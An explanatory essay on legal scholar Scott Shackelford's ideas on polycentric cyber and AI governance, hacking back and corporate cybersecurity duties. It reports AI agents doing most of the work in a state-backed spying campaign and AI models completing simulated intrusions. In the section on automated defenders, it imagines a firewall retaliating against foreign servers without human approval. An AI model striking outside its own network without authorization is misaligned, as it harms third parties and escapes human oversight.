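# Scott Shackelford on AI, Cybersecurity and Corporate Responsibility

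## Who is Scott Shackelford, and what ideas does he bring from cybersecurity to AI?

Scott J. Shackelford is an American legal scholar who works on cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against attack. Since 2019 he has also written about how governments and firms should govern artificial intelligence (AI). He is provost professor of business law and ethics at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. In August 2025 he also became associate vice president and vice chancellor for research at the Bloomington campus, according to the Ostrom Workshop, a research center at the university.

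Shackelford's main argument is that no single government or treaty can secure the internet, so states, companies, standards groups and international organizations have to share the job. He makes much the same argument about AI. He developed it first for cybersecurity, mostly before the AI systems now in use existed, so its value for AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Career and writings

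Shackelford grew up in Indiana and studied economics and political science at Indiana University, where he now teaches. He earned a law degree from Stanford in 2009 and a doctorate in politics and international studies from Cambridge in 2012. According to his curriculum vitae, his dissertation was about the "global commons", areas such as the high seas and outer space that no state owns. He joined the Kelley School in 2010, became head of the Ostrom Workshop's program on cybersecurity and internet governance in 2016, and became head of the whole Workshop in 2019. He also directed the university's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research from 2022 to 2025. The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded the Workshop, and he draws on their ideas in nearly all his writing on technology.

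That center's profile page, *Scott Shackelford*, credits him with more than 100 articles, chapters and opinion pieces, along with several books. The first book, *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations* (2014), contains the fullest early version of his framework. In 2020 he published *Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age*, which discusses cyberspace alongside other shared domains, and an introduction to the "internet of things" (everyday devices with a network connection). He edited *Cyber Peace* (2022), a multi-author collection, with Frederick Douzet and Chris Ankersen. *Forks in the Digital Road* (2024), written with Scott Bradner, is a history of the decisions that shaped the internet.

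AI is a small part of this output. His curriculum vitae, from about 2022, lists his research interests as cybersecurity, privacy and comparative property rights, international law and relations, and sustainability. Of the eleven newest articles on it, two have AI in the title. "Governing AI" was written with Rachel Dockery. "Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?" (2022), written with Isak Nti Asare and three others, compares national AI strategies. Both came out before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

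He has continued to work on AI since then. In an undated article from about early 2024, the Kelley School of Business listed him as one of Indiana University's three co-leads in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate, had just formed the consortium to help develop guidelines for measuring AI systems and making them safer. According to the same article, he wrote a book on the metaverse with the economist Jeff Prince that has a chapter on AI, and his students and Microsoft's Responsible AI team were planning to survey proposed state AI laws. He is still better described as a cybersecurity scholar who also writes on AI.

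### Polycentric governance

Shackelford brings the idea of polycentric governance from cybersecurity to AI. In polycentric governance, many overlapping bodies make rules and no single one is in charge. *Taxis, Taxis and Governance in the Vehicles-For-Hire Industry*, a study of the taxi trade, traces the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in 1951 described science as "the mutual adjustment of a large number of centres". Each scientist looks at what the others have found and decides what to do next, without anyone directing research as a whole. Ten years later Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American metropolitan areas, where dozens of towns and special districts provide services side by side.

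Vincent Ostrom later defined the term more strictly. In his account, a polycentric system has many formally independent units that choose to take account of one another by cooperating, competing, quarreling and settling their quarrels. A group of regulators who ignore each other would therefore not be polycentric.

Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, supplied the evidence by studying fisheries and water supplies, resources that economists expected people to ruin. They expected this because of the "tragedy of the commons", in which each fishing crew keeps everything it catches but shares the damage to the stock with everybody else, so every crew has a reason to take too much. The traditional remedies are private ownership, state ownership or a legal regime of common property. Ostrom found communities that had avoided ruin by writing and policing their own rules, often with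 help from courts or public agencies, and drew from them a set of "design principles" for lasting institutions.

Shackelford's case for cyberspace begins at the same point. In *Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age*, he works through the three remedies and their limits before turning to polycentric governance and the design principles. Like the fishing crew, a company that puts off security updates saves money while others may be harmed, in this case because criminals can use its machines to attack them. The comparison is loose, since private firms own most of the cables and computers, and an attack does not use up the internet as overfishing uses up a fishery. But in both cases, those who could prevent the harm do not bear all of it.

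*Exploring the Meaning of Cyber Peace* (2014), a post on Cambridge University Press's blog, uses Elinor Ostrom's terms to argue that "a single governmental unit" often cannot manage a global collective action problem such as climate change or, potentially, cyber attacks. Organizations working at several levels can try different policies, which may improve cooperation and compliance and make the arrangement easier to adapt. On this view, top-down rules from a regime built around one treaty or institution could also crowd out good practices that engineers, firms and communities have developed for themselves.

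In *Toward Cyber Peace*, Shackelford (2013) cited three organizations as evidence that the internet already worked partly in this way. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a nonprofit that coordinates domain names. The Internet Engineering Task Force is a loose body of engineers that writes technical standards and holds meetings anyone may join. The International Telecommunication Union is a United Nations agency whose members are states. He contrasted bottom-up governance with the state-centered approach then gaining ground in the International Telecommunication Union. That contest has continued, and in 2022 Shackelford and colleagues described a growing list of countries, including China, that practice "cyber sovereignty", under which each government controls what it regards as its own part of the network.

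In practice, this means a division of labor. The 2014 book has chapters on technical flaws, critical national infrastructure, competition as a spur to better private-sector security, and the law of war. Companies both govern and are governed in this scheme, which is why his work on what they owe to others matters so much to it.

### Cyber peace

Shackelford sees polycentric governance as a way to achieve cyber peace, by which he means a stable, secure and rights-respecting cyberspace, not just the absence of cyber war. *Cyber Peace* sets out four pillars: respect for human rights, wider internet access along with good security practice, governance that brings governments and private groups together, and stability linked to sustainable development.

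The approach differs from ordinary security policy in hard cases. A government that could read every message might catch more hackers, but it would fail the first pillar. In Peter Dorfman's magazine profile, *IU Prof Is 'Thought Leader' In the Fight for Cyberpeace*, Shackelford likewise favors strong encryption and opposes laws that would give governments a back door into private data. He also wants a federal body to investigate cyber breaches the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

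Dorfman credits him with helping to coin the term, although a panel of the World Federation of Scientists was already working on the concept in 2009. His more distinctive contribution was combining the concept with the Ostroms' theory. *Inside the Global Drive for Cyber Peace* draws lessons from UN peacekeeping, then reviews separate initiatives as parts of one polycentric effort. These include the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, UN expert groups and the proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention.

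Even some of his collaborators have expressed doubts about the concept. The first chapter of *Cyber Peace* endorses the pillars as worthy aims but questions whether cyber peace is a kind of peace. The question is fair, because a country could expand internet access and make progress on sustainable development while attacks on its hospitals doubled, and the four pillars give no obvious way to weigh that progress against the attacks.

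### "Governing AI"

In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. The *Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy* later published the article. H2O's *AI and the Law*, an open casebook for law students, assigns three of its sections as an overview of corporate and international forms of AI governance.

Shackelford and Dockery identify a lack of coordination among AI regulators. State, national and international regulators were all considering what to do about AI, they write, but had little idea how their efforts might support one another. This differs from the familiar complaint that AI has too few rules, because even many sensible rules could achieve little if each regulator works alone.

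Their answer is "nested governance", particularly among the United States, the European Union and China. The word "nested" has a history in the Ostroms' work, where one of Elinor Ostrom's design principles holds that large resource systems do best when they are organized in layers, with small units handling local matters and larger ones handling problems that cross local boundaries. For example, a farmers' group might share out the water in one canal, while a federation of such groups decides how much each canal receives. Under this principle, the three powers could keep their own AI laws as long as those laws fit within some common framework. This aim is more modest than creating a world AI agency but more demanding than letting each power act alone.

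The article's main example is autonomous vehicles, which suit its argument because they fall under several layers of rules at once. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while states license drivers and decide who may use the roads. Carmakers also sell across borders, and diplomats have had to update the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, to account for driverless cars. A gap between two layers of rules can leave a passenger or pedestrian unprotected.

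In 2019 this was largely a question about the future, but it no longer is. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) describes parts of American cities where Waymo's driverless taxis are so common that one of them, with one of the article's authors on board, could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room. The example has limits, because a state can keep a car off its roads, but a local regulator has much less control over an AI model that runs on a distant server and reaches users through a website.

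### The objection from fragmentation

Critics of decentralized governance would say that much of this treats disorder as a strength. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the most careful account of decentralization's drawbacks, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes.

Fragmented governance can produce treaties that work against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The treaty therefore undermined the aims of other environmental treaties for decades before governments amended it. Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which a government or firm takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. When developing countries sought to deal with intellectual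 property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer states moved the matter to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the World Trade Organization. Fragmentation also favors those who can afford to attend every meeting, which charities and poor countries often cannot. Separate bodies and agreements do sometimes consolidate, as trade agreements eventually did in the World Trade Organization, but Cihon and colleagues point out that this took decades, with much inaction along the way.

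They add two reasons why AI may be a harder case than most. Some policy tools, such as controls on computing power, affect almost every use of AI, so separate bodies are likely to conflict. Computing power and expertise are also highly concentrated, so their owners are unusually free to choose a forum. Something similar happens inside the United States, including in Shackelford's own example. *Future of AI Is in the States*, a study of autonomous vehicle policy, notes that states compete for technology companies' business, which helps the companies bargain for favorable terms.

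Polycentric theorists can reasonably reply, as Elinor Ostrom argued, that many centers can start work at once, at different scales, and learn from one another's experiments, while a central body must first get everyone to agree. Cihon and colleagues accept much of this, and attribute slowness mainly to centralized institutions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A single body can also fail all at once, or fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. Even forum shopping can help. Campaigners for a landmine ban lost patience with one set of talks, took the issue elsewhere and won a treaty. Cihon and colleagues don't choose between centralized and polycentric governance, and recommend watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps.

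More recent work leans toward Shackelford's view, at least as a description of what is feasible. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) regards some fragmentation in global AI governance as inevitable because the United States, the EU and China approach digital technology so differently. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) goes further, citing Ostrom's fieldwork to argue that a distributed system may suit AI better than any single point of control.

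Yet the reply is more convincing as an argument against a single world treaty than as an answer to the charge of disorder. Experiments teach something only if somebody compares the results, and by Vincent Ostrom's definition, independent units form a polycentric system only if they take account of one another. Many units are working on AI policy. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the previous year's total, of which almost 150 became law. It is harder to find units adjusting to one another. According to *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026), the American, Chinese and European frameworks are moving further apart, and the resulting tensions hinder wider cooperation.

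Shackelford and Dockery's diagnosis has therefore held up well. Their remedy faces a difficulty that the irrigators Ostrom studied mostly did not. Farmers on one canal can see who is taking too much water, and they have to live with each other afterwards. The United States, the European Union and China are rivals, and there is no higher authority to settle disputes over effects that cross their borders.

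## How does he think AI changes cyber attack and defense, and does the evidence agree?

Shackelford has written a lot about cyber attacks but much less about how AI changes them. He has mostly described AI in general terms, as helping both attackers and defenders. His views on private defense are far more developed. They come largely from two comparative studies of what companies may do when attacked, both written before AI could run most of an attack by itself.

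### What he has said about AI

Shackelford's early work contains little about AI in cyber attack and defense. In the abstract of "Governing AI" (2019), he and Dockery single out autonomous vehicles and do not mention cyber attacks. That same year, in one clause of the fifty-page *Rethinking Active Defense*, Shackelford, Charoen and colleagues wrote that threats to companies had become so complex that others were increasingly calling for AI to help manage them.

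His fullest statement comes from an interview for the Cybersecurity Guide podcast, recorded in about January 2024. In it, he ranked large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and AI more broadly as the top technological trend in cybersecurity, "both on offense and defense". Most of his examples of attack predated this trend. He said criminals could do serious damage without much skill by renting ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, or by using hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. He added that taking down a country's power grid still required great sophistication. On defense, he mentioned local governments that were short of money and staff and were working out how to use AI. He also blamed more than 90 percent of breaches on failures of basic security, such as people clicking on things they shouldn't.

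He said in that interview that AI might turn out to be a fad, although it did not seem to be going away. That now looks unlikely, but few people in early 2024 foresaw how quickly AI would become able to break into networks.

He has said very little about attacks on AI systems themselves. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short report by American experts, includes these attacks among its three topics but concentrates on the other two, the use of AI in attack and in defense. Attackers can corrupt the data from which a model learns, or feed it misleading inputs. A company that entrusts its security to an AI system may therefore also acquire a new weakness.

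### Private defense and hacking back

The Carnegie Endowment traces the term "active defense" to the US military and notes that some people use it for making a thief's work harder inside one's own network, while others use it as a euphemism for hacking back. The mildest measures are installing firewalls and encrypting data. A company can go further by setting up "honeypots", decoy files or machines that lure intruders and record what they do, or by planting "beacons" in its files that report where a thief has taken them. The most aggressive measure is breaking into the attacker's computers to gather evidence, delete stolen data or shut the attack down.

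In the United States, the main legal boundary is roughly the edge of the company's own network. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorization. Stewart Baker, a former homeland security official, has suggested that a company may still follow its own stolen data onto a thief's machine. The law professor Orin Kerr replies that the act protects the owners of computers, not the owners of data. In Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back*, the former Justice Department lawyer John Carlin broadly agrees with the stricter reading. He concludes, in a passage Schneier (2025) quotes in *On Hacking Back*, that the law permits specific defensive measures that affect only the victim's own systems or data, but probably forbids entering or damaging the hacker's systems unless the government authorizes or oversees the operation.

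*Rethinking Active Defense* describes a case that shows why people are tempted to cross the boundary. In 2003 Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, was investigating an intrusion at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Sandia forbade him to hack back, so he planted fake intelligence documents, followed the thieves who took them, and eventually found gigabytes of American defense secrets on a server in South Korea. Sandia fired him, and in 2007 a jury awarded him $4.7 million. Shackelford and his co-authors say the hackers worked for the Chinese state, but a counterattack on the server would have hit South Korea, an American ally.

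Shackelford's first long treatment of the subject was fairly optimistic. *Proactive Cybersecurity* (Craig, Shackelford and Hiller, 2015) catalogued the practices of more than twenty companies, including IBM, Deloitte and Lockheed Martin, studied four security programs in depth, and compared the laws of the G8 countries. Hacking back was only one part of its findings. The programs it studied distanced themselves from hacking back and sold services such as intelligence about attackers and real-time analysis. Most of the laws dealt with unauthorized access and were older than the industry. The paper criticized policymakers for repeatedly returning to the hack-back question when they could have been spreading good security standards.

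Singapore stood out in their comparison because a recent amendment to its computer misuse law let a minister direct a person or company to counter a threat to critical infrastructure and protect them from prosecution for doing so. The home affairs ministry said this could include striking first. Craig and colleagues saw this as a middle ground because the state kept control while using private skill, but they warned that a slow bureaucracy could make the power useless.

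Shackelford was warier by 2019, when he, Danuvasin Charoen, Tristen Waite and Nancy Zhang compared the American states and Congress with China, Singapore, Thailand, Australia and the G7. They found a long-standing reluctance to allow hacking back, but it showed signs of weakening. All fifty American states had outlawed unauthorized access, yet Georgia's legislature had passed a bill permitting some active defense, which the governor vetoed at the urging of technology firms. A bill in Congress, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, would have shielded companies that took certain measures after telling an FBI-led task force. Nobody had publicly assessed how Singapore's scheme was working.

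He gave his reasons for caution most plainly in *When it Comes to Cyber Security, Passive Defense is Best* (2019), an op-ed in Undark. Victims often don't know who attacked them, sometimes for years. An American company that wrongly blamed a Chinese state-owned firm and struck back could set off a conflict between the two countries. And if American companies may strike back, foreign companies will want the same right against American networks. He would therefore encourage firms to gather intelligence and report intrusions, and discourage or even prevent them from acting aggressively.

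The journal article ends with a stricter position, that any law permitting active defense should cover only its passive forms, under close government oversight, and only for the worst attacks on civilian critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this would restrict honeypots, which the same article describes as becoming a mainstay of good security. He and his co-authors probably meant measures that reach outside the company's network, such as beacons, but they do not say so. They preferred a different solution, an "attribution council" that would investigate attacks independently without assigning liability.

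Supporters of hacking back object that purely passive defense often fails and has almost no consequences for the attacker. In early 2015 the security firm FireEye reported that intruders had got into 96 percent of the 1,600 networks it monitored the year before. FireEye sold an alternative to ordinary defenses, so it had an interest in a high figure, but the general point is hard to dismiss. Shackelford replies that hacking back might help the company that does it and still leave the internet less safe for everyone else. He supports this with comparative law and cases rather than measurements of how often retaliation escalates. Such measurements would be hard to get because companies that retaliate illegally seldom publish the results.

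### When the defender is automated

He made these arguments about human defenders, but the boundary he draws applies fairly well to AI because it depends on whose network an action affects, not on who takes the action. If a company's AI system mistakenly flags an employee's laptop as infected and disconnects it from the network, the employee loses an afternoon's work. If the same system mistakenly flags a server in another country as the source of an attack and disables it, the error harms someone with no connection to the company.

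Speed makes the second mistake more dangerous. At a panel reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, the computer scientist James Mickens imagined a firewall that traces an intrusion to London or Berlin and retaliates without human approval. He compared the likely result to high-frequency trading, where algorithms react to one another in real time. Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, doubted that careful, precise strikes by Google or Microsoft would be typical. She expected the right to strike back to attract less cautious companies with fewer lawyers.

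Automation also undermines the safeguards that were supposed to make limited hacking back acceptable. Notice to the FBI, a minister's authorization in Singapore and an attribution council all require people to look at evidence, which takes time. If an attack takes minutes, a company must either wait for permission and respond too late or get permission in advance, before any official can check the particular target. *Rethinking Active Defense* suggested that an American pilot program might build on Singapore's experience. Automation seems to weaken the case for that compromise and strengthen the case for companies staying inside their own networks. The article also lists manipulation by the attacker among the dangers of active defense, and an intruder who learned how an automated system picks its targets might be able to turn it against a third party.

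### Who gains from AI so far

The best-known real case is a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's own Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, to target about thirty organizations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that Anthropic was highly confident the Chinese state backed the attackers.

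The campaign supports Shackelford's general view that AI would help attackers. It is weaker evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out advanced attacks, since this group presumably had skilled people already. AI saved them labor, which let them go after some thirty targets at once. The case also matters for attribution, because the company that supplied the tool was the one that noticed the pattern. This gives some support to sharing responsibility for security among many organizations, but no supplier would have been watching if the attackers had run a freely available model on their own machines.

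Laboratory tests also suggest that cyberattacks require less skill than they used to. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The institute says AI systems could barely manage apprentice-level security tasks in 2023, while the 2026 models completed nearly all of those and up to 73 percent of expert-level tasks. It stressed that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, so the tests do not contradict what Shackelford said in 2024 about power grids, which are large and presumably better defended. But many of the local governments he mentioned in the same interview have small, weakly defended networks, so this limit offers them less reassurance.

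Whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall is still in dispute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects and concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer. The National Academies experts, however, think attackers are likely to gain in the near term and defenders may gain later. They reason that an attacker needs only one way in and can automate much of the search for it, while a defender's work of checking alerts, coordinating between teams and installing fixes without breaking anything is harder to speed up.

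Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, one of the report's authors, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* that the aim should be to shorten the period in which attackers are ahead, and that this depends on investment, incentives and cooperation between government and business. Restricting access to the most capable models may give defenders more time, but she and her co-authors do not think it is enough.

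This position is more definite than Shackelford's "both on offense and defense", and probably a better guide for someone deciding what to do this year. But it is still a judgment. The same experts say no widely accepted method exists for measuring AI's abilities in this field, so nobody can yet track the balance between attack and defense.

### Organizations that fall behind

An average would hide large differences between organizations. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organizations will lose even if the best-equipped ones gain. They call the ones that lose "trailing-edge organizations", which are firms that run old software, have few security staff and tend to install updates late.

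Their argument starts from a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. If a system has 100 flaws and the defender has fixed ten, an attacker who finds any five will almost certainly have one that still works. If the defender has fixed 99, the five will probably all be useless. Real systems keep acquiring new flaws, so the arithmetic is never this simple, but it shows why AI could make Google safer and a small manufacturer less safe. Google can use AI to find and fix its flaws, whereas the manufacturer may have nobody to install the fixes.

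Such firms have survived partly because skilled criminals are scarce and choose profitable targets. If an attack costs $5,000 in labor and brings in $2,000 on average, no sensible criminal will attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes a target without having changed anything. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey to show how many firms may be exposed. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

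The paper predicts large numbers of cheap attacks on ordinary firms. The 2025 spying campaign does not confirm this, because it was the work of a state-backed group that targeted about thirty organizations. The survey figures do fit Shackelford's complaint about neglected security basics. But Murphy and Stone go further, arguing that attackers with AI will find and use flaws sooner, so a firm that only catches up with today's good practice will still be too slow.

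Their argument supports the premise behind Shackelford's emphasis on shared responsibility. When a badly protected firm loses its customers' card numbers, the customers bear much of the harm, and the firm is rarely liable for it. The weakest organizations also can't solve their security problems by hiring. Some of Shackelford's work is meant to help such organizations. In the 2024 interview he described a plan by Indiana University, Purdue University and the state to assess the security of 400 local governments over the following couple of years, and a clinic in which students help local governments and nonprofits.

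The argument gives less support to the voluntary side of his approach. Trailing-edge firms already have plenty of advice about updates and passwords. Many have decided, reasonably from their own point of view, that following it costs more than it saves, and Murphy and Stone expect most of them to change their minds only after an expensive attack. An assessment can show such a firm its weaknesses, but it doesn't change the firm's reasons for ignoring them.

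## What do firms and their boards owe, in his view?

Shackelford thinks a firm owes care to the people its weak security could hurt, not only to its shareholders. He calls this cybersecurity due diligence, meaning the effort a state or firm must make to find, prevent and respond to cyber risks that it creates or could control. He later studied a similar idea in American state law, the requirement of "reasonable" cybersecurity. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary data breaches, and applying it to companies that build or use AI takes further reasoning, most of which is not his.

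### From states to firms

In the leading case on due diligence between states, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

It is much less clear whether the same rule obliges a country to stop an attack that passes through its computers. Shackelford, Scott Russell and Andreas Kuehn examined that question in *Unpacking the International Law on Cybersecurity Due Diligence* (Chicago Journal of International Law, 2016). In *Understanding Cybersecurity Due Diligence*, a short version for general readers in HuffPost, Shackelford wrote that there was no consensus, at the court or elsewhere, on when such a country must block an attack. He and his co-authors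 therefore compared what the United States, China and Germany were doing, and also looked at what companies did. He wanted industry norms to inform national policies and, through them, the international rule.

That has happened slowly, if at all. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a notice from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes due diligence as well established in international law generally. But for cyberspace, states have recognized it only as part of a voluntary framework.

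The move from states to firms also has a weak point, because "due diligence" means something different in business. Albania had a duty to protect other people's ships, whereas a company that checks the books of a firm it wants to buy is protecting itself. Much of Shackelford's evidence about companies concerns this self-protective kind of diligence. He quotes a former Justice Department official, Jason Weinstein: "When you buy a company, you're buying their data". He also cites a survey by the law firm Freshfields in which 78 percent of respondents said buyers did not examine cybersecurity in depth, although 83 percent thought the discovery of past breaches could stop a deal. Practice has since improved, according to the law firm Masuda Funai's *Cybersecurity Due Diligence Remains a Critical Focus in U.S. M&A Transactions* (2026), which calls cybersecurity a central part of such checks. But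 a buyer who finds a leak can ask for a lower price, which does not help the customers whose data leaked.

*Human Rights and Cybersecurity Due Diligence* (Shackelford, 2017) partly closes this gap. Shackelford starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should assess its actual and possible effects on people's rights, act on what it finds, track how well its response works, and tell others about it. A firm that stores medical records would then have to consider how a leak would affect patients as well as the firm's share price. He argues that companies should manage cybersecurity and human rights together, as parts of sustainable development. This version of his idea is more demanding and more useful for AI, since many of the people an AI system can harm have no contract with the company that made it.

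In Shackelford's view, a diligent firm decides which data most needs protection and uses its personnel policies to guard against dishonest insiders. It checks the security record of vendors and partners, then continues to monitor vendors' systems. It has a plan for responding to incidents, which includes sharing information with the government and other companies, and it reviews the whole policy regularly. These are ordinary measures, but he complains that most firms still wait for something to go wrong.

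### What counts as reasonable

A lawsuit is harder for a firm to ignore than advice about good practice. In negligence cases, courts compare what a firm did with a standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 21 states in 2022 with general laws requiring businesses to adopt data security practices. Most of these laws express the standard as "reasonable" measures and leave the details open.

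Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023), in *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity*, looked for those details in statutes and cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has never defined reasonable cybersecurity, but its orders imply a security program with someone in charge, a risk assessment, safeguards that match the risks, and regular testing. In one case it accused the hotel group Wyndham of storing payment card data in readable text and failing to use firewalls. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power to bring that case, and in 2018 another told the agency to be more specific about what it requires.

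The three authors also surveyed organizations in Indiana, working with a state cybersecurity council and a business research center. They emailed more than 3,000 public and private organizations and received 197 complete responses, about 6 percent. An organization's size mattered much more than whether it belonged to a critical sector such as energy or government.

| Share of respondents | 50 or fewer employees | More than 50 employees |
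|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about a cyber incident | 38% | 64% |
| Took steps to prevent incidents | 74% | 94% |
| Took steps to limit the damage | 56% | 87% |
| Used an outside framework for decisions | 17% | 48% |
| Had cyber insurance | 36% | almost 70% |
| Reported a successful attack in the past three years (of those who answered) | 9% | 41% |

Actual cybersecurity practice is probably worse than the survey results indicate. Organizations that answer a survey about cybersecurity are likely to care about it, and those with more than 250 employees made up 19 percent of the sample but only about 1 percent of Indiana's organizations. Small organizations may have reported few attacks partly because some went unnoticed. The authors make these points themselves and treat the results as exploratory.

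They are less careful about the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST's voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, which they call the dominant framework "used by most small and medium-sized businesses". The CSF was the most popular framework, but only 17 percent of small organizations used any framework, and 53 percent of those used the CSF, which is about one small organization in eleven.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) suggests that courts need not define "reasonable" as whatever similar firms do, which would set a very low standard for small businesses. In that case, a federal appeals court held that tugboats caught in a coastal storm were unseaworthy because they had no radios to receive weather reports, even though radios were not yet standard in the industry. Shackelford and his co-authors conclude that legal standards rise as technology advances. Although this goes beyond what they wrote, a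 court might one day use the same reasoning to fault a company for not using an AI tool that finds security flaws cheaply, even if few of its competitors had one.

### Safe harbors and sliding scales

Ohio has tried to give firms more certainty through a safe harbor, a rule that protects a firm from some or all liability if it followed a recognized framework. Under a 2018 law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by proving that it followed a written security program and reasonably conformed to one of several frameworks. No company has to take part. Utah and Connecticut later passed similar laws, according to the security firm HALOCK. Indiana's attorney general proposed a safe harbor in 2020, but it never took effect. Shackelford and colleagues think it failed partly because it was too rigid, favoring the CSF alone, and they prefer Ohio's choice of frameworks.

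Unlike free advice, a safe harbor gives a neglectful firm a reason to change, but that reason is only as strong as the firm's fear of being sued. A small manufacturer that expects never to pay for its customers' losses gains little from protection against liability. Safe harbors also reward a firm for what it can document, and the authors concede that proving compliance may be harder than defining what is reasonable. The Center for Internet Security's *Reasonable Cybersecurity* says regulators and courts increasingly want to see security that was appropriate, documented and based on a risk assessment. That advice is sensible, though the center has a stake in the matter because it publishes one of the frameworks that Ohio accepts.

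Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis doubt that any single standard can suit every firm. They propose a "sliding scale" that would require every firm to take basic precautions. Any further duty would depend on how sensitive the information is and on whether a safeguard's benefits exceed its costs.

Tschider (2023), in *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty*, reaches a similar position from the courts' perspective. She divides the duty into a static part, based on industry practice, and a dynamic part, based on the risks of the particular situation. One case Shackelford discusses shows why both parts matter. A bank knew that criminals were recording its customers' keystrokes to commit fraud but did not monitor accounts for suspicious activity. A federal appeals court found its security unreasonable because of what the bank knew, regardless of what other banks were doing.

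Tschider is more sympathetic to firms that suffer attacks. She points out that skilled and persistent attackers can defeat even strong security, so a breach does not prove carelessness, although she also cites an estimate that 80 percent of attacks are reasonably preventable. AI could make carelessness harder to judge. If it gives ordinary criminals the abilities of skilled ones, more firms will be able to say they were outmatched, and courts will have to decide which of them should have foreseen the attack.

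*Revisiting Reasonable Cybersecurity*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, is much harsher than Shackelford about current law, calling it "an incoherent and ineffectual mess" in which the most culpable parties do not necessarily bear the costs. Its remedy, a flexible test of reasonableness, is close to his. But it describes the states' efforts, which he sees as useful experiments, as half-measures that courts struggle to apply. His own survey gives this criticism some support, because 34 percent of respondents did not know whether their organization used an outside framework, and firms that are unaware of the states' experiments will find it hard to learn from them.

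### A worked example

The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has put the cost-benefit part of the duty into a formula based on a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand:

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden, or cost, of security measures, P is the probability of harm, and H is the size of that harm. The number 1 marks the measures a firm had, and 2 marks those it could have had. When the inequality holds, the extra safeguard would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, so leaving it out was unreasonable.

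Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million breach from 5 percent to 2 percent. (These numbers are invented and come from neither Sedona nor Shackelford.) The expected loss falls from $500,000 a year to $200,000. The firm should buy the safeguard because the $300,000 saving is more than it costs.

Whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on whose losses count. If $6 million of the $10 million falls on customers who never get it back, the firm itself saves only 3 percent of $4 million, or $120,000. A firm that looks only at its own accounts will not spend $200,000 to save that much, even though the safeguard would save the firm and its customers $300,000 combined. This is a simple version of Shackelford's case for a legal duty.

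AI can change this calculation in several ways. If it doubles the chance of a breach both with and without the safeguard, to 4 and 10 percent, the saving rises to $600,000, and the firm should be willing to spend up to twice as much as before. But if AI also helps attackers get around the safeguard, so that the chance falls only from 10 percent to 9, the saving is just $100,000. The firm then faces more danger but has less reason to buy this safeguard, so it needs a different one. AI may also make safeguards cheaper. For a small business facing a $1 million breach, the original safeguard saves $30,000 a year, far less than it costs. If AI brings the price down to $20,000, it becomes reasonable to demand that the business buy it.

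Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis admire the Sedona test but worry that a judge or shop owner would find it confusing, and that the figures it requires often do not exist. The second worry is more serious for AI. Breach records from 2022 are of little use for estimating the chance of an attack by software agents in 2026, and the result in the example depends on the difference between two small percentages that nobody can measure well.

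### Reporting, trustmarks and insurance

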